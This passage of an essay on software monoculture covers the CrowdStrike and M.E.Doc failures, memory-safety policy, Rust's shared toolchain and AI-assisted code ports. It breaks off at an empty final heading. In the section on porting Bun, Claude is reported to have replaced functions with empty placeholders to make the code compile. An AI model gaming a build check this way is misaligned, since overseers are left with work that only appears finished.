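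A program that reaches most of a country's businesses needs very good security, and M.E.Doc's was bad. Rascagneres and Maynor (2017), who worked on the investigation at Talos, called it a "small accounting software app" and said that breaking into its servers would have been trivial in several ways. Its yearly risk would have been higher than the 5% in the firewall example. Its customers had little reason to look into its security, because they had bought it to do their taxes.

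### The CrowdStrike outage

Endpoint detection software monitors each of an organisation's computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, one of the largest suppliers, sent out a new configuration file for its product, Falcon. The file was only meant to update the list of things Falcon looks for, but an error in it made Falcon crash. Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so Windows crashed too. Falcon also loads during startup, so the machines crashed again each time they restarted.

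In *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. Even so, the outage grounded flights, took broadcasters off the air and cut people off from healthcare and banking, as Insurance Journal (2024) reports. If the affected devices had been spread evenly, a company with a thousand computers would have lost fewer than ten and might hardly have noticed.

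Part of the explanation is that organisations install endpoint detection on all or nearly all of their computers. McKenzie, in *Why the CrowdStrike bug hit banks hard*, notes that companies employ people to find the machines that don't have it yet. An organisation that used Falcon could therefore lose most of its Windows machines in one morning, including those its technicians needed to repair the others. This created a repair queue, in which lost time grows much faster than the number of machines affected.

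The customers also differed from computer owners in general. Microsoft explained the size of the disruption by saying that many of the customers ran critical services. When an airline's check-in desks stop working, the harm extends to all its passengers, but the figure of 8.5 million counts only the computers that failed.

The outage also affected organisations whose own computers were fine. Some branches of banks with working systems ran out of cash because they were serving other banks' customers as well as their own. McKenzie needed cash that day to pay building contractors in Chicago, and tried three banks without success. One of them offered him its cash machine, but the fraud check for large withdrawals seems to have depended on a server that ran Falcon.

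Few banks had prepared for this. According to *CrowdStrike outage spurs rethink on 'critical' vendors*, their risk teams had not generally rated CrowdStrike as a critical supplier. That mistake is understandable if you consider only what a bank loses when its security monitoring stops for a day, and not what the software can do to the computers it runs on.

### Requiring a category or requiring a product

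After the outage, several writers blamed compliance. *Consequences of Compliance* (Nolan, 2024) argued that meeting certification requirements had created a captive market for CrowdStrike "and a few other competitors". TechRadar's opinion article *The tech industry's vulnerabilities exposed by CrowdStrike outage* went further, saying that 50 to 90% of the affected companies would probably have been fine if they hadn't installed such software solely for compliance, though a range that wide looks like a guess.

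A rule can require a bank to have some kind of malware protection without requiring a particular product, such as CrowdStrike's Falcon. There is decent evidence that compliance pushed organisations towards buying endpoint detection, but much less that it pushed them towards CrowdStrike.

McKenzie explains how regulatory guidance leads American banks to buy endpoint detection software. Their supervisors share an information security handbook, whose malware section lists twelve kinds of measures that managers should consider, from allowing only approved programs to training staff, without naming any product. But a bank must also give its examiner a risk analysis, and usually pays consultants to write it. The consultants reuse a template that includes endpoint detection, because buying it is an easy way to answer the malware section. CrowdStrike's salespeople then supply a document that explains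 which of the examiner's requirements the purchase will satisfy. A fairly open list of suggestions thus becomes a near-certain purchase, although the bank can still choose the vendor.

CrowdStrike's market share fits this account. The news site Verdict puts it at almost 18% of the endpoint security market. If rules had forced customers to use a single supplier, the share would be closer to M.E.Doc's. Many organisations would also have bought endpoint detection without any rule, because ransomware is expensive and the software often works. McKenzie himself says there are good security reasons for having it on every machine.

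A supplier with 18% of the whole market can have a much larger share of one industry or city. Someone who needs cash in Chicago cares how many local banks use the same product, and the national figure doesn't show this. McKenzie writes that CrowdStrike won a lot of business in industries close to government, partly because it put so much effort into compliance documents. Such documents favour large suppliers, who write them once and reuse them for thousands of customers. So a rule that requires only a category of product can also lead to some concentration.

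Requiring a category of security software can do harm even when no supplier dominates the market. If ten suppliers each had a tenth of the endpoint market, fewer banks would fail on the same day, which would be a big improvement, but each bank would still have one program that could stop all of its computers at once. Nolan adds that a company that has satisfied its auditors by buying such a product may neglect other protections, such as dividing its network into separate zones or limiting what each user can do. Those measures add less risk of their own, but they are harder to demonstrate to an auditor than a purchase.

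A bank that uses a different security product from other banks can stay open when an outage closes them. An article in ProMarket defends concentration in the security industry by citing Schneider and Birman's argument that diversity multiplies the number of attacks that can succeed somewhere in a system. But that argument applies mainly to firms that mix products on their own networks, and the July outage was a supplier's mistake, not an attack.

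### What makes a mandate harmful

The cases differ in several ways that affect how much harm a shared product can do.

| | South Korean banking programs | M.E.Doc | CrowdStrike Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule required | Certificates from designated authorities, a national encryption method, types of security program | Tax reports | Protection against malware |
| Who picked the product | The bank, for its customers | Each business | Each business |
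| Reach | 97% of online banking users had at least one | 80 to 90% of firms | Almost 18% of the endpoint market |
| Access to the computer | Beyond what browsers allow | Enough for an update to run any code | The kernel |
| Updates | Through each institution's website, often years late | Automatic | Automatic, to everyone at once |
| Way out | Often none | Another way of filing | Another supplier |

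A rule that names a product, or approves only one or two, removes the variety that would otherwise limit the damage. Leaving out product names helps but isn't enough. South Korea's 2006 regulation required types of program rather than specific products, but bank customers still had no choice because the banks chose for them. In Ukraine, M.E.Doc became almost universal even though the basic legal requirement was to file a tax report. A better test is how many realistic ways to comply are open to the person whose computer is at risk.

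The harm a bug can do depends on the software's privileges, or what it is allowed to do on a computer. A bug in a government-mandated calculator app would give people some wrong sums, but a bug in the kernel can stop the machine. Security software tends to have high privileges because it has to watch other programs, so security mandates are riskier in this respect than most mandates. Competition policy can complicate efforts to reduce those privileges. Microsoft told the *Wall Street Journal* that an understanding with the European Commission prevented it from moving other companies' security products out of the kernel, since its own could run there. The Commission disputes this.

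When a supplier makes a mistake or is broken into, automatic updates spread the harm to all its customers within hours. Falcon's customers couldn't delay its configuration files. Nolan accepts that sending them out more slowly would leave some customers exposed to new attacks for longer, but notes that a fault this severe usually shows up within minutes, so even a short staged release would have caught it. Slow updates are dangerous too, because flaws in old versions give attackers years to use them, even if they don't bring everyone down at once. Yun and colleagues found one South Korean insurer distributing a February 2019 version of a program when a public service was distributing an August 2023 version. Of their 48 volunteers, 27 had at least one program from 2022 or earlier.

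Not letting people opt out makes these problems worse, because people who refuse a product add variety without burdening anyone else. In the South Korean survey, 52% said they would not have used the programs if they had been optional. If they meant it, letting customers refuse would have protected about half of them from the 2023 attacks.

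## What governments ask for on memory safety and what it has achieved

Government pressure to use memory-safe languages is much weaker than the rules that put security programs on South Korean computers. Most of the documents are advice, and none requires Rust or any other single language. They are aimed mainly at the companies that write software, so customers don't have to install anything.

### What the documents ask for

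The National Security Agency (NSA) was an early advocate of memory-safe languages. Its *Software Memory Safety* (2023) recommended using them "when possible" and listed nine. CISA's *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (December 2023), mentioned earlier, came from agencies in five countries and asked for plans it called "memory safety roadmaps". NSA's announcement of that document, *U.S. and International Partners Issue Recommendations to Secure Software Products* (2023), named six suitable languages and advised companies to evaluate several.

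Two months later, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) added its support. Its *Back to the Building Blocks* (2024) argued that in most cases a memory-safe language is the most efficient way to make software much more secure. For existing products, it suggested rewriting the riskiest functions or libraries first. It treated spacecraft as an exception, because their software needs close control of the hardware and predictable timing. C, C++ and Rust all meet those conditions, but ONCD said that Rust had "not yet been proven in space systems", and suggested looking at safer chips in the meantime.

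CISA and the FBI were blunter. The first version of their list of bad practices set a date of 1 January 2026, according to *Software Makers Encouraged to Stop Using C/C++ by 2026* (Crouse, 2024). The agencies revised the list after 78 public comments. The second version, *Product Security Bad Practices* (CISA and FBI, 2025), calls it dangerous to start a new product line for critical infrastructure in C or C++ when a memory-safe language is readily available. It also says that makers of existing products should publish a memory-safety roadmap by the end of 2025, unless support for the product ends before 2030. The roadmap should put the riskiest code first, such as code that handles network traffic or encryption. The agencies state that the document is non-binding and "imposes no requirement".

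In June 2025, the NSA and CISA published a more cautious paper. In its announcement, the NSA (2025) urged organisations to consider whether memory-safe languages were practical for them, and said that adopting one did not mean rewriting all existing code. In the paper, the agencies also covered ways to make other languages safer, and acknowledged that these languages sometimes "remain practical necessities" (quoted in ITPro's *Want to build more secure software*).

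The closest the United States came to a general rule on memory safety was a broader requirement on secure software development. From 2022, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, told them to obtain statements from software producers that they followed certain secure development practices. OMB withdrew that requirement in January 2026 in memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), which called the process "unproven and burdensome". The memorandum doesn't mention memory safety. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware, and they may keep using the old form for producers' statements. The law firm Wiley Rein expected many contractors to keep seeing the form in the short term (*OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate In Favor Of A Risk-Based Approach*, 2026).

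The US military has its own purchasing rules. DoD CIO's *Software Fast Track Initiative* (2025) announced a reform of how the Pentagon buys, tests and approves software. ExecutiveGov describes an instruction that requires component lists and risk assessments for outside code. By May 2026, the Pentagon was adding memory-safety guidance to its purchasing process without making it mandatory.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding law for companies that sell software and connected devices in the EU, and its duties take effect in stages during 2026 and 2027. It sets general security requirements but lets makers choose the programming language. *Use-After-Free Landscape* calls the Act's pressure toward memory-safe languages "implicit". Companies that must report and fix exploited flaws will presumably want fewer of them.

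Australia has the most direct wording. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for software development* (2026) tells developers to use memory-safe languages "or less preferably memory-safe programming practices", whether people or AI write the code. A related control, *ISM-0938*, favours choosing applications from vendors with a record of doing the same. Both are part of a manual, not a statute, so they bind an organisation only if another rule requires it to follow the manual.

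| Text | Whom it addresses | Legal force | What it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap guidance, December 2023 | Software makers | None | C#, Go, Java, Python, Rust and Swift, among others |
| White House report, February 2024 | Software and hardware makers, researchers | None | "Dozens" of languages, with safer chips and mathematical proofs as complements |
| CISA and FBI list, January 2025 | Makers of software for critical infrastructure | None | Any memory-safe language, with hardware or compiler protections in the meantime |
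| NSA and CISA paper, June 2025 | Software makers and other organisations | None | Memory-safe languages where practical, safer use of others elsewhere |
| M-26-05, January 2026 | US federal agencies | Binding on agencies | No position on languages |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Companies selling digital products in the EU | Law | No language prescribed |
| Australian manual, September 2026 | Organisations that follow the manual | Depends on other rules | C#, Go, Java, Ruby, Rust, Swift and similar, or safe practices as second best |

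### After the roadmap date

CISA and the FBI had asked companies to publish roadmaps by the end of 2025. There appears to be no official list of companies that did, and no sign that either agency checked. They did not ask companies to submit the roadmaps, so anyone who wanted a count would have to look through vendors' websites one by one.

*C++ Safety State of the Union* (2026), by the Wrocław C++ group wrocpp, called the American document a directive and described vendors without a roadmap as "out of compliance with the policy framing". This overstates the legal force of the date, because nobody can fine a company for ignoring it.

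The same article shows that the guidance still had an effect. In February 2025, Bjarne Stroustrup, the creator of C++, warned the language's standards committee of "unprecedented, serious attacks on C++". That month, the committee's safety group voted on how to respond. One option was profiles, sets of extra rules that a compiler could enforce on ordinary C++ code. The other was Safe C++, which would add Rust-style checks on how long each piece of memory remains valid. Nineteen members chose profiles, nine chose Safe C++ and eleven wanted both.

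The 2026 version of C++ includes a hardened standard library, which can check for some common memory errors while a program runs. The committee postponed the feature for enforcing profiles to the 2029 version. Advice to leave C++ has prompted its maintainers to make it safer, which is fairly encouraging for anyone worried about monoculture, though it would be less so if the profiles feature were delayed again.

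### What Google measured on Android

The best evidence that memory-safe languages work comes from Google's Android team. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory errors fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. In 2019 the share was above the industry's typical 70%. Google was already adding Rust to Android in 2020, years before the White House report, so the figures provide a lot of evidence about the effects of changing languages and very little about whether official advice causes companies to change.

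Vander Stoep also estimates the density of memory-safety flaws in each language. Google had found one potential flaw in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. It was a buffer overflow in an image library, and Google fixed it before release. Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 per million lines. The density in Rust is therefore about 5,000 times lower, which Vander Stoep reports conservatively as more than 1,000 times.

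A rate based on a single flaw is imprecise, but luck is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. If the true rate were 2 flaws per million lines, Google should have found about ten, and the chance of finding no more than one would be about 1 in 2,000.

The difference in the code's age is a more serious problem. Most of Android's Rust is only a few years old, so people have had much less time to look for flaws in it than in the C and C++. If they have found only a tenth of the Rust flaws, the real difference is 500-fold instead of 5,000-fold. The C and C++ figure also includes code from before Google adopted some of its current testing tools. A fairer test would compare new Rust with new C++ from the same period. The gap would probably shrink, but it is unlikely to disappear.

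Rust lets programmers switch off some of its protections in blocks marked "unsafe", often to work with hardware or with code in other languages. This is a common objection to Rust, and the data is relevant to it too. About 4% of Android's Rust, or roughly 200,000 lines, is in such blocks. At the historical C and C++ rate, those lines alone would contain about 200 memory-safety flaws. Vander Stoep suggests that they contain fewer partly because most of Rust's checks still apply inside the blocks and reviewers look at them more closely.

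Google compared recent Rust changes with recent C++ changes to measure how smoothly development went. It tracked changes from 2023 to 2025, grouped them by size, and counted only those by its own Android developers, many of whom work in both languages. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. Among medium and large changes, Google rolled back Rust ones about a quarter as often as C++ ones.

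However, matching changes by size doesn't make them equally difficult. A C++ change is more likely to touch an old component that many other parts of Android rely on, and such a change can easily break something, whatever the language. Google also chose where to use Rust, and presumably didn't start where it fit worst.

The rollback result may matter more for simultaneous failures than the security result. A bad change that reaches every phone can do damage without an attacker, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did on its customers' computers. Google measured all withdrawn changes, most of which probably never reached a customer, so the fourfold difference may not hold for faults that escape into public releases. If it did, it would be a large improvement, but still smaller than the roughly sevenfold gain needed in the firewall example to justify moving everybody to one product at *a* = 2.

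Results outside Android are patchier. Google has replaced Chromium's code for reading PNG images, web fonts and the JSON data format with Rust versions. Its work on the Linux kernel is at an earlier stage, with one Rust driver in production by November 2025. *Memory Safety at Scale* (Rebert, 2026), a slide deck by someone who works on memory safety at Google, still relied on the Android post for evidence. An independent replication at another large company would add more to the evidence than another year of Android data.

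### The cost of changing languages

Critics of the policy have a good point about cost. Watson and colleagues write that the world has several billion lines of C and C++, and that replacing all of them is probably impossible in practice. In Bloomberg's *US Pushes Software Developers to Embrace Memory Safe Languages* (2025), one company says that rewriting all its C++ would be "impractical". Volunteers maintain some of the existing C and C++ code. *Report reveals reliance on memory-unsafe languages in OSS projects* (Williams, 2024) describes a check of 172 critical open-source projects, 52% of which contained code in memory-unsafe languages. Even the NSA warned that memory safety "can be costly in performance and flexibility", as quoted in Nextgov's *The Federal Government is Moving on Memory Safety for Cybersecurity* (2022).

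The main reply is that companies can get much of the benefit by changing languages only for new code. Rebert points to research showing that vulnerabilities have a half-life, because people keep finding and fixing them. Suppose a hypothetical program has 1,000 hidden memory errors with a half-life of three years. If developers stop adding new ones, 500 remain after three years and 250 after six, even if nobody rewrites the old code. Android followed this approach.

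The half-life argument is weaker for code that nobody maintains, where flaws stay until someone exploits them. It is also of limited reassurance to the owner of a system with 250 flaws left, since an attacker may need only one. In its guidance, the American government therefore also asks companies to rewrite the most exposed parts first.

Watson and colleagues reply that a software company pays for the switch, while its customers and the public bear most of the cost of flaws in its software. Switching can therefore be a bad investment for the company but a good one for society. That argument alone supports paying companies to switch, or making them liable for flaws, as much as it supports telling them which languages to use.

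AI may greatly change how much work it takes to make existing software memory safe. In slides, Rebert guesses that the world's software could be memory safe by 2060, or by 2035 if AI translates old code and speeds up software work by 10 to 100 times. Rebert also considers the possibility that AI progress levels off and mass rewrites remain impractical, but there has been no sign of that since.

### Making C and C++ safer

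Companies can also keep their C and C++ code and add protection beneath it. The most ambitious option is CHERI, the processor design mentioned earlier. On an ordinary processor, a pointer is just a number that tells a program where to find something in memory, and the program can change it to point anywhere. On a CHERI processor, each pointer also carries the limits of the memory it may reach and what the program may do there. The processor checks these on every access, and a hidden marker shows whether anyone has tampered with the pointer. The processor would therefore stop the C program from the earlier example when it tries to write the ninth byte of "Christopher".

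Developers usually have to recompile their programs for CHERI and adapt parts of them, which is far less work than a rewrite. They also need new chips, which are still rare. Watson and colleagues report early deployment of CHERIoT-Ibex, a small Microsoft processor for connected devices. CHERI is also much better at stopping out-of-bounds access than use after free. To prevent use after free, the system has to find old pointers to memory that a program has freed, for example by scanning for them. Rebert says that prototypes carry "a heavy tax" in performance.

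Some protections are easier to adopt but cover less. Arm's memory tagging, already in some phones, gives each block of memory and the pointers to it matching tags. Watson and colleagues class it as probabilistic because an attacker can guess or leak a tag. The Wrocław group reports that hardening Google's C++ library slowed programs by only 0.3% and uncovered more than 1,000 bugs. It also says that another Google technique, MiraclePtr, cut use-after-free bugs in Chrome by 57%. Attackers still exploited at least two such bugs in Chrome in 2026.

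Fil-C, a compiler that adds memory safety to existing C and C++ programs, is more thorough but has more overhead. Rebert quotes estimates that programs compiled with it need up to four times as many processor cycles and three to six times as much memory. A company might accept that for a small network service, but not for a phone's operating system.

Hardware protection would remain useful even if AI rewrote most old software. Rebert notes that browsers contain compilers that produce machine code while a web page runs. Rewriting such a compiler in Rust makes the compiler safer, but Rust doesn't check the machine code that the compiler produces. Operating systems also have to work with hardware in ways that no language can fully check.

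The official texts allow for these alternatives but mostly rank them lower. CISA and the FBI present hardware and compiler protections as measures to use while moving to a memory-safe language, and the Australian manual puts safe practices second. Watson and colleagues favour outcome-based wording, which would not rank the options. The agencies' ranking is reasonable for reducing memory errors, because memory-safe languages are available now and CHERI chips mostly aren't. But companies have less reason to invest in an alternative that the government treats as temporary.

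### Whether companies shaped the policy

Some critics suspect that large companies with investments in Rust shaped the policy to suit themselves. Technology companies did endorse the ONCD report, and the White House (2024) published their endorsements with those of academics and civil society groups. In *White House, Craig Newmark Support Memory Safe Software*, Gran (2024) wrote proudly that Prossimo, which works on memory safety for internet infrastructure, was the only American charity that the report referenced. Google supplies the best evidence for the policy and also has the largest stake in it looking good.

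None of this shows that a company wrote the policy, and parts of the policy are evidence against it. The agencies recommend languages with competing backers, including Microsoft's C#, Apple's Swift and Oracle's Java. The policy also states that Rust was unproven in spacecraft, which a document written to sell Rust would probably have left out.

But companies can benefit from a policy without having lobbied for it. Google could fill much of a roadmap by describing work it had already done, while a small maker of factory controllers with twenty years of C code would have to plan and pay for new work. Companies also have few memory-safe languages to choose from for low-level code. Java, Go and Python reclaim unused memory automatically while a program runs, which makes them a poor fit for much of an operating system or the software inside a device. Vander Stoep describes Java and Kotlin as complementary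 to languages such as C++ and Rust, not interchangeable with them. SPARK, a language based on Ada, is suitable, but far fewer programmers know it. So a company that wants to stop writing low-level code in C++ will often end up with Rust, and nearly all Rust developers use the same compiler and package registry.

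## What becomes shared when software moves to Rust

Suppose a developer writes a small Rust program that reads a week of temperatures from a JSON file and prints the average. The developer adds Serde, the usual Rust package for reading data formats like JSON. Rust's build tool, Cargo, downloads Serde and its dependencies from crates.io. The compiler, rustc, then checks the code, and its borrow checker rejects anything that might keep using memory after giving it back. LLVM, a separate project, generates the machine code. The finished program also contains parts of Rust's standard library, which handles everyday jobs such as opening files.

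A bank that writes its payment system in Rust will probably depend on all of these too. C and C++ developers have more choice at most steps, though they share more than the table shows.

| Step | Rust | C and C++ |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the code | rustc | GCC, Clang, Microsoft's MSVC and others |
| Generating machine code | Usually LLVM | GCC, LLVM (through Clang), MSVC and others |
| Standard library | One | Several |
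| Getting packages | crates.io | Operating systems, several registries, copied code |

### One compiler for nearly everyone

If rustc wrongly accepts dangerous code, no second compiler in common use will catch the mistake. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes four ways to look for such errors with AI models. In one, the model tries to prove that a program is correct, and each failed proof points to a possible bug. In *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, Faisal (2026) reports that Claude tried to prove the safety of Rust code without "unsafe" blocks and found dozens of counterexamples. One was a five-line program that reads memory after freeing it, which rustc accepted because of a bug that had been there for more than seven years. A month earlier, *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae,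 2026) described memory-safety bugs in the standard library, some of which ordinary safe code can trigger.

Every Rust developer shares these flaws, but they are less serious than they sound. Attackers can usually control a program's input but not its source code, so a compiler flaw helps them only if the program already contains the odd pattern the compiler mishandles. C compilers don't try to reject use after free in general, so at worst a few lines of Rust are as unprotected as ordinary C. A determined search also finds bugs in most large programs. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, lists macOS and Linux among the other software in which the tests found bugs.

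The exception is a package author who writes the odd pattern on purpose. Caleb Stanford, a computer scientist at the University of California, Davis, and his co-authors give examples showing that Rust's guarantees don't generally cover other people's packages, even those that contain only safe code. A company that treats "no unsafe blocks" as proof that a package is harmless is therefore mistaken.

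Moving to Rust adds less dependence on LLVM than on rustc, because Clang also uses LLVM. Google already compiles the C++ in Android and Chrome with Clang, so replacing that code with Rust leaves it with the same code generator. Microsoft connected rustc to the code generator of its own C++ compiler, according to the Rust Foundation's September 2026 guest post, *Rust Is Tier-1 Language at Microsoft*. More than 100 of its repositories now build that way. Microsoft did this to make Rust work well with its Windows tools, but it also means that a bug in LLVM need not affect those programs. They still depend on rustc to check the code.

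### The second compiler

The rule for internet standards mentioned earlier, which requires at least two independent implementations in wide use, would currently exclude Rust. *Gccrs after libcore* (Corbet, 2025) describes progress on gccrs, a Rust compiler that would be part of GCC. In October 2025, two engineers were working on it full time, with about ten regular contributors. They were aiming to support Rust 1.49, which dates from 2020, plus the newer features the Linux kernel needs.

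The gccrs developers hoped that their compiler would be able to build Rust's core library by early 2026, but they seem to have missed that date. In the gccrs progress report for March 2026, type-checking the core library was 12% complete, compiling the kernel's Rust code was 25% complete, and Drop was at 0%. Drop is the feature that cleans up automatically when a program has finished with something, and the kernel uses it to release locks. A kernel compiled without Drop could take a lock and never release it, so everything waiting for that lock would hang.

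Developers sometimes confuse gccrs with rustc_codegen_gcc, which is closer to what Microsoft did. The latter keeps rustc's checks and replaces only LLVM, using GCC to generate the machine code. That protects against a bug in LLVM, but not against the seven-year-old bug in rustc. Corbet reports that few people seem willing to use it. A Rust developer replied in the comments that the only reason was that it was hard to install.

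Some Rust developers worry that a rival compiler would split the language, as happened to some extent with C. The Linux kernel relied so heavily on GCC's own extensions to C that developers needed years to make it compile with Clang. If gccrs accepted code that rustc rejects, package authors would have to support two slightly different languages, and some users would become tied to one compiler. In *gccrs*, Cohen (2024) promises that the team won't let this happen. The team wants gccrs to behave exactly like rustc and will propose any new features through Rust's normal process. To discourage early use, it requires users to type an option that ends in "incomplete-and-experimental-compiler-do-not-use".

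The team keeps the two compilers consistent partly by reusing code from the Rust project, including Polonius, which is meant to become Rust's next borrow checker. Cohen is surely right that small differences in borrow checking would annoy users, but once both compilers use Polonius, they will also share its mistakes. The team also plans to compile Rust's existing standard library, so gccrs would inherit flaws like the ones Bae found. A finished gccrs would still be useful, for instance for checking one compiler against the other, but it would be far less independent of rustc than GCC is of Clang.

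### Packages and the libraries they replace

Packages matter more than the compiler for most attacks, because they handle the input an attacker sends. In 2023, Serde's maintainer began shipping part of the package as a precompiled binary. Many users objected because its contents were hard to check. One person had changed what ran on a large share of the world's Rust build machines, though nobody was harmed and the maintainer dropped the binary after the complaints.

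Google (2026) describes adding Rust to the modem firmware of its Pixel phones by compiling in hickory-proto, a public package for looking up internet addresses, along with the packages it depends on. A flaw in hickory-proto could now affect phone modems as well as servers. Modem makers who each write their own C code for this job produce more memory errors, but the errors differ from one maker to another.

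C and C++ code is just as concentrated in other areas. *HEIF Heist*, by the security company Hacktron, describes flaws in libheif and libde265, two libraries that decode a common format for phone photos. Hacktron says an attacker could have used such flaws to run code at Slack and Meta or to copy OpenAI's private repositories. The libraries usually come as part of other image tools, so many of the affected companies had probably never chosen them. Shared C code is harder to count because C has no equivalent of crates.io, but that doesn't make it less common.

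On Linux, many C programs load the same system copy of a library, so one update fixes them all. A Rust program normally contains its own copies of its packages and the standard library, so its developer has to rebuild and release it to deliver a fix. This slows the spread of both fixes and faulty updates.

### Three failures that memory safety did not prevent

In April 2024, the Rust project disclosed a flaw in its standard library, CVE-2024-24576, with the maximum severity score of 10. It affected Windows programs that run batch files (simple scripts) with text from an untrusted user. When one Windows program starts another, it passes the command and its arguments as a single string. Rust added quotation marks so that the receiving program would split the string in the right places. But Windows runs batch files through cmd.exe, which splits strings by different rules. A user could submit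 a file name containing a quotation mark and an ampersand, and cmd.exe would treat the text after the ampersand as a new command.

Node.js, PHP and Haskell needed fixes for the same problem, while Python, Go and Ruby added warnings to their documentation. Their developers had written their libraries separately, but the same strange Windows behaviour affected them all, so using a variety of languages did not prevent this common-cause failure. Rust's library was also partly at fault, because its documentation had guaranteed that arguments would be passed on safely. Because Rust has one standard library, one team could write the fix, in version 1.77.2, but it protected users only after developers rebuilt their programs.

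The security company Edera disclosed another flaw, CVE-2025-62518, in October 2025. It affected async-tar, a Rust package for reading tar archives, and several packages that had started as copies of it. A tar archive stores files one after another, each with a header that gives its size. Some files have both an old header and a newer one, and the sizes in them can differ. The packages used the size in the old header to find where the next file began, even when the newer one gave the correct size. If the old header gave a size of zero, they read the file's contents as more entries in the archive. An attacker could therefore hide one archive inside another. A scanner that read the sizes correctly would find one harmless file, but the vulnerable program would unpack the hidden ones, possibly overwriting files it needed.

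This was a logic error that a programmer could make in any language. Shared code made it much worse, because a developer comparing the packages would have seen several that looked independent but had the same bug. The most popular copy, tokio-tar, had over five million downloads and no active maintainer, and Edera had to track down the people behind the others one by one.

The third failure involved no attacker. Cloudflare filters and speeds up traffic for about a fifth of all websites. According to its account, on 18 November 2025 its engineers changed the permissions on a database, which caused a query to return duplicate rows. The duplicates ended up in a file that Cloudflare's bot detector uses, and servers around the world fetched the new file within minutes. The file now had more than the 200 entries that the program reading it had room for. The Rust code correctly returned an error,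 but the next step called `unwrap`, which takes the result if there is one and otherwise stops the program. Sites including X and ChatGPT showed error pages, and most traffic took about three hours to recover.

Cloudflare's operations were mainly at fault, because it sent the file everywhere without checking its size or trying it on a few servers first, much as CrowdStrike had done. Many sites failed together because they all relied on Cloudflare. Rust stopped the program safely, roughly as designed, although its compiler accepts `unwrap` without a warning.

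Some Cloudflare customers were still on an older version of the program, written mostly in Lua. It read the same file and kept running, but it gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked likely bots also blocked real people. On 5 December, a different change crashed the older program but did not affect the Rust one. Neither outage stopped both programs, though running two presumably made more work for Cloudflare's engineers.

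### How AI speeds up the move

Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript software, with over 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner wrote it in Zig, a language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he describes using Anthropic's Claude to port all 535,496 lines to Rust in 11 days, for about $165,000. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. He estimates that the port would have taken three engineers about a year, and says it would never have happened without AI.

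Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to turn each common pattern in Zig into Rust. Claude wrote this up as a guide and also listed how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Sumner tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated each file, two others looked for reasons the translation was wrong, and another applied their corrections. Up to 64 copies worked at once. The new code then had to compile and pass Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks and don't depend on the language Bun is written in.

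Sumner had to steer the process a lot. Copies of Claude interfered with each other's files until he forbade certain commands. When he asked Claude to make the code compile, it replaced some functions with empty placeholders. He also had to tell the reviewers to reject long comments that excused workarounds.

The port introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Zig's `assert(...)` runs the code inside the brackets in every version of the program, while Rust's `debug_assert!(...)` skips it in the version that users get. Claude translated an `assert` containing a step that the program needed into a `debug_assert!`, so Bun worked for developers and failed for some users. The two reviewers that had checked that line were also Claude.

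Google has used AI on a smaller and more heavily shared piece of code, giflib, a C library that reads GIF images. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes the rewrite in Rust. 何 (2026), in *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* ("Google's Gemini helps port C code to Rust and unexpectedly finds a zero-day"), reports that engineers gave Gemini about 3,000 lines of C and kept the function names so that existing programs could use the new version unchanged. People had to correct how Gemini handled memory ownership and lifetimes, especially where Rust exchanges data with C.

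They then used differential testing, giving the Rust and C versions the same input, more than 30 million real GIFs, and checking that both produced identical images. Google also ran 200 million automated tests over six days, which found two bugs in the original C code, one of which let it write outside its memory. An outside researcher later reported the memory bug as CVE-2026-26740, but by then Google had switched to the Rust version. Debian's *CVE-2026-26740* lists three releases of the Linux distribution as vulnerable. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) adds that the rewrite kept the library's speed, and that AI translations still need human oversight.

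Differential testing is a strong check on whether a translation matches the original, but what it catches depends on how much of the original code the test keeps. Runtime Verification, a company that used the method on part of the Linux kernel, deliberately kept the code that decides how much memory to set aside. The bug it cared about came from a mismatch between that step and the next one, so a test that provided plenty of memory would have hidden it. The method also can't catch a mistake that both versions make. *SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,653 C programs and found that some kinds of vulnerability survived the translation. The best of those models, GPT-4o, is far behind current ones, but a better model that translates a program faithfully will reproduce its faulty logic too.

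Google was confident enough to remove the operating-system sandbox that had isolated its image decoding, and this reduced delays. That choice is more questionable than the rewrite, because a sandbox can contain flaws in rustc and the standard library as well as in the decoder. Without it, Google depends more on components that every Rust user shares.

If many projects use the same model for translation, they may also share its mistakes. Suppose a model always mistranslates `assert` in the way described above, and one library in ten contains a line where this matters. If the model translated 500 libraries, 50 would have the same kind of bug. Five hundred separate teams might well make more mistakes in total, but an attacker would have to find them one at a time. Large translation programmes are already under way or proposed. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* describes work for an American defence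 research programme on translating C to Rust, and IFP, a think tank, proposes "The Great Refactor", which would systematically rewrite important open-source libraries in Rust.

A repeated mistake is at least easier to repair, because once somebody finds it in one library, they can search for it in the other 499. Project owners could also have a model from a different developer review the translation, which might help if the two models tend to make different mistakes. Sumner writes that until recently, choosing a language was a one-way decision for a project like Bun. But if a company can port its code to Rust in 11 days, it can probably leave Rust about as quickly, so AI weakens lock-in even as it brings more software to the same toolchain.

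### Whether the exchange is worthwhile

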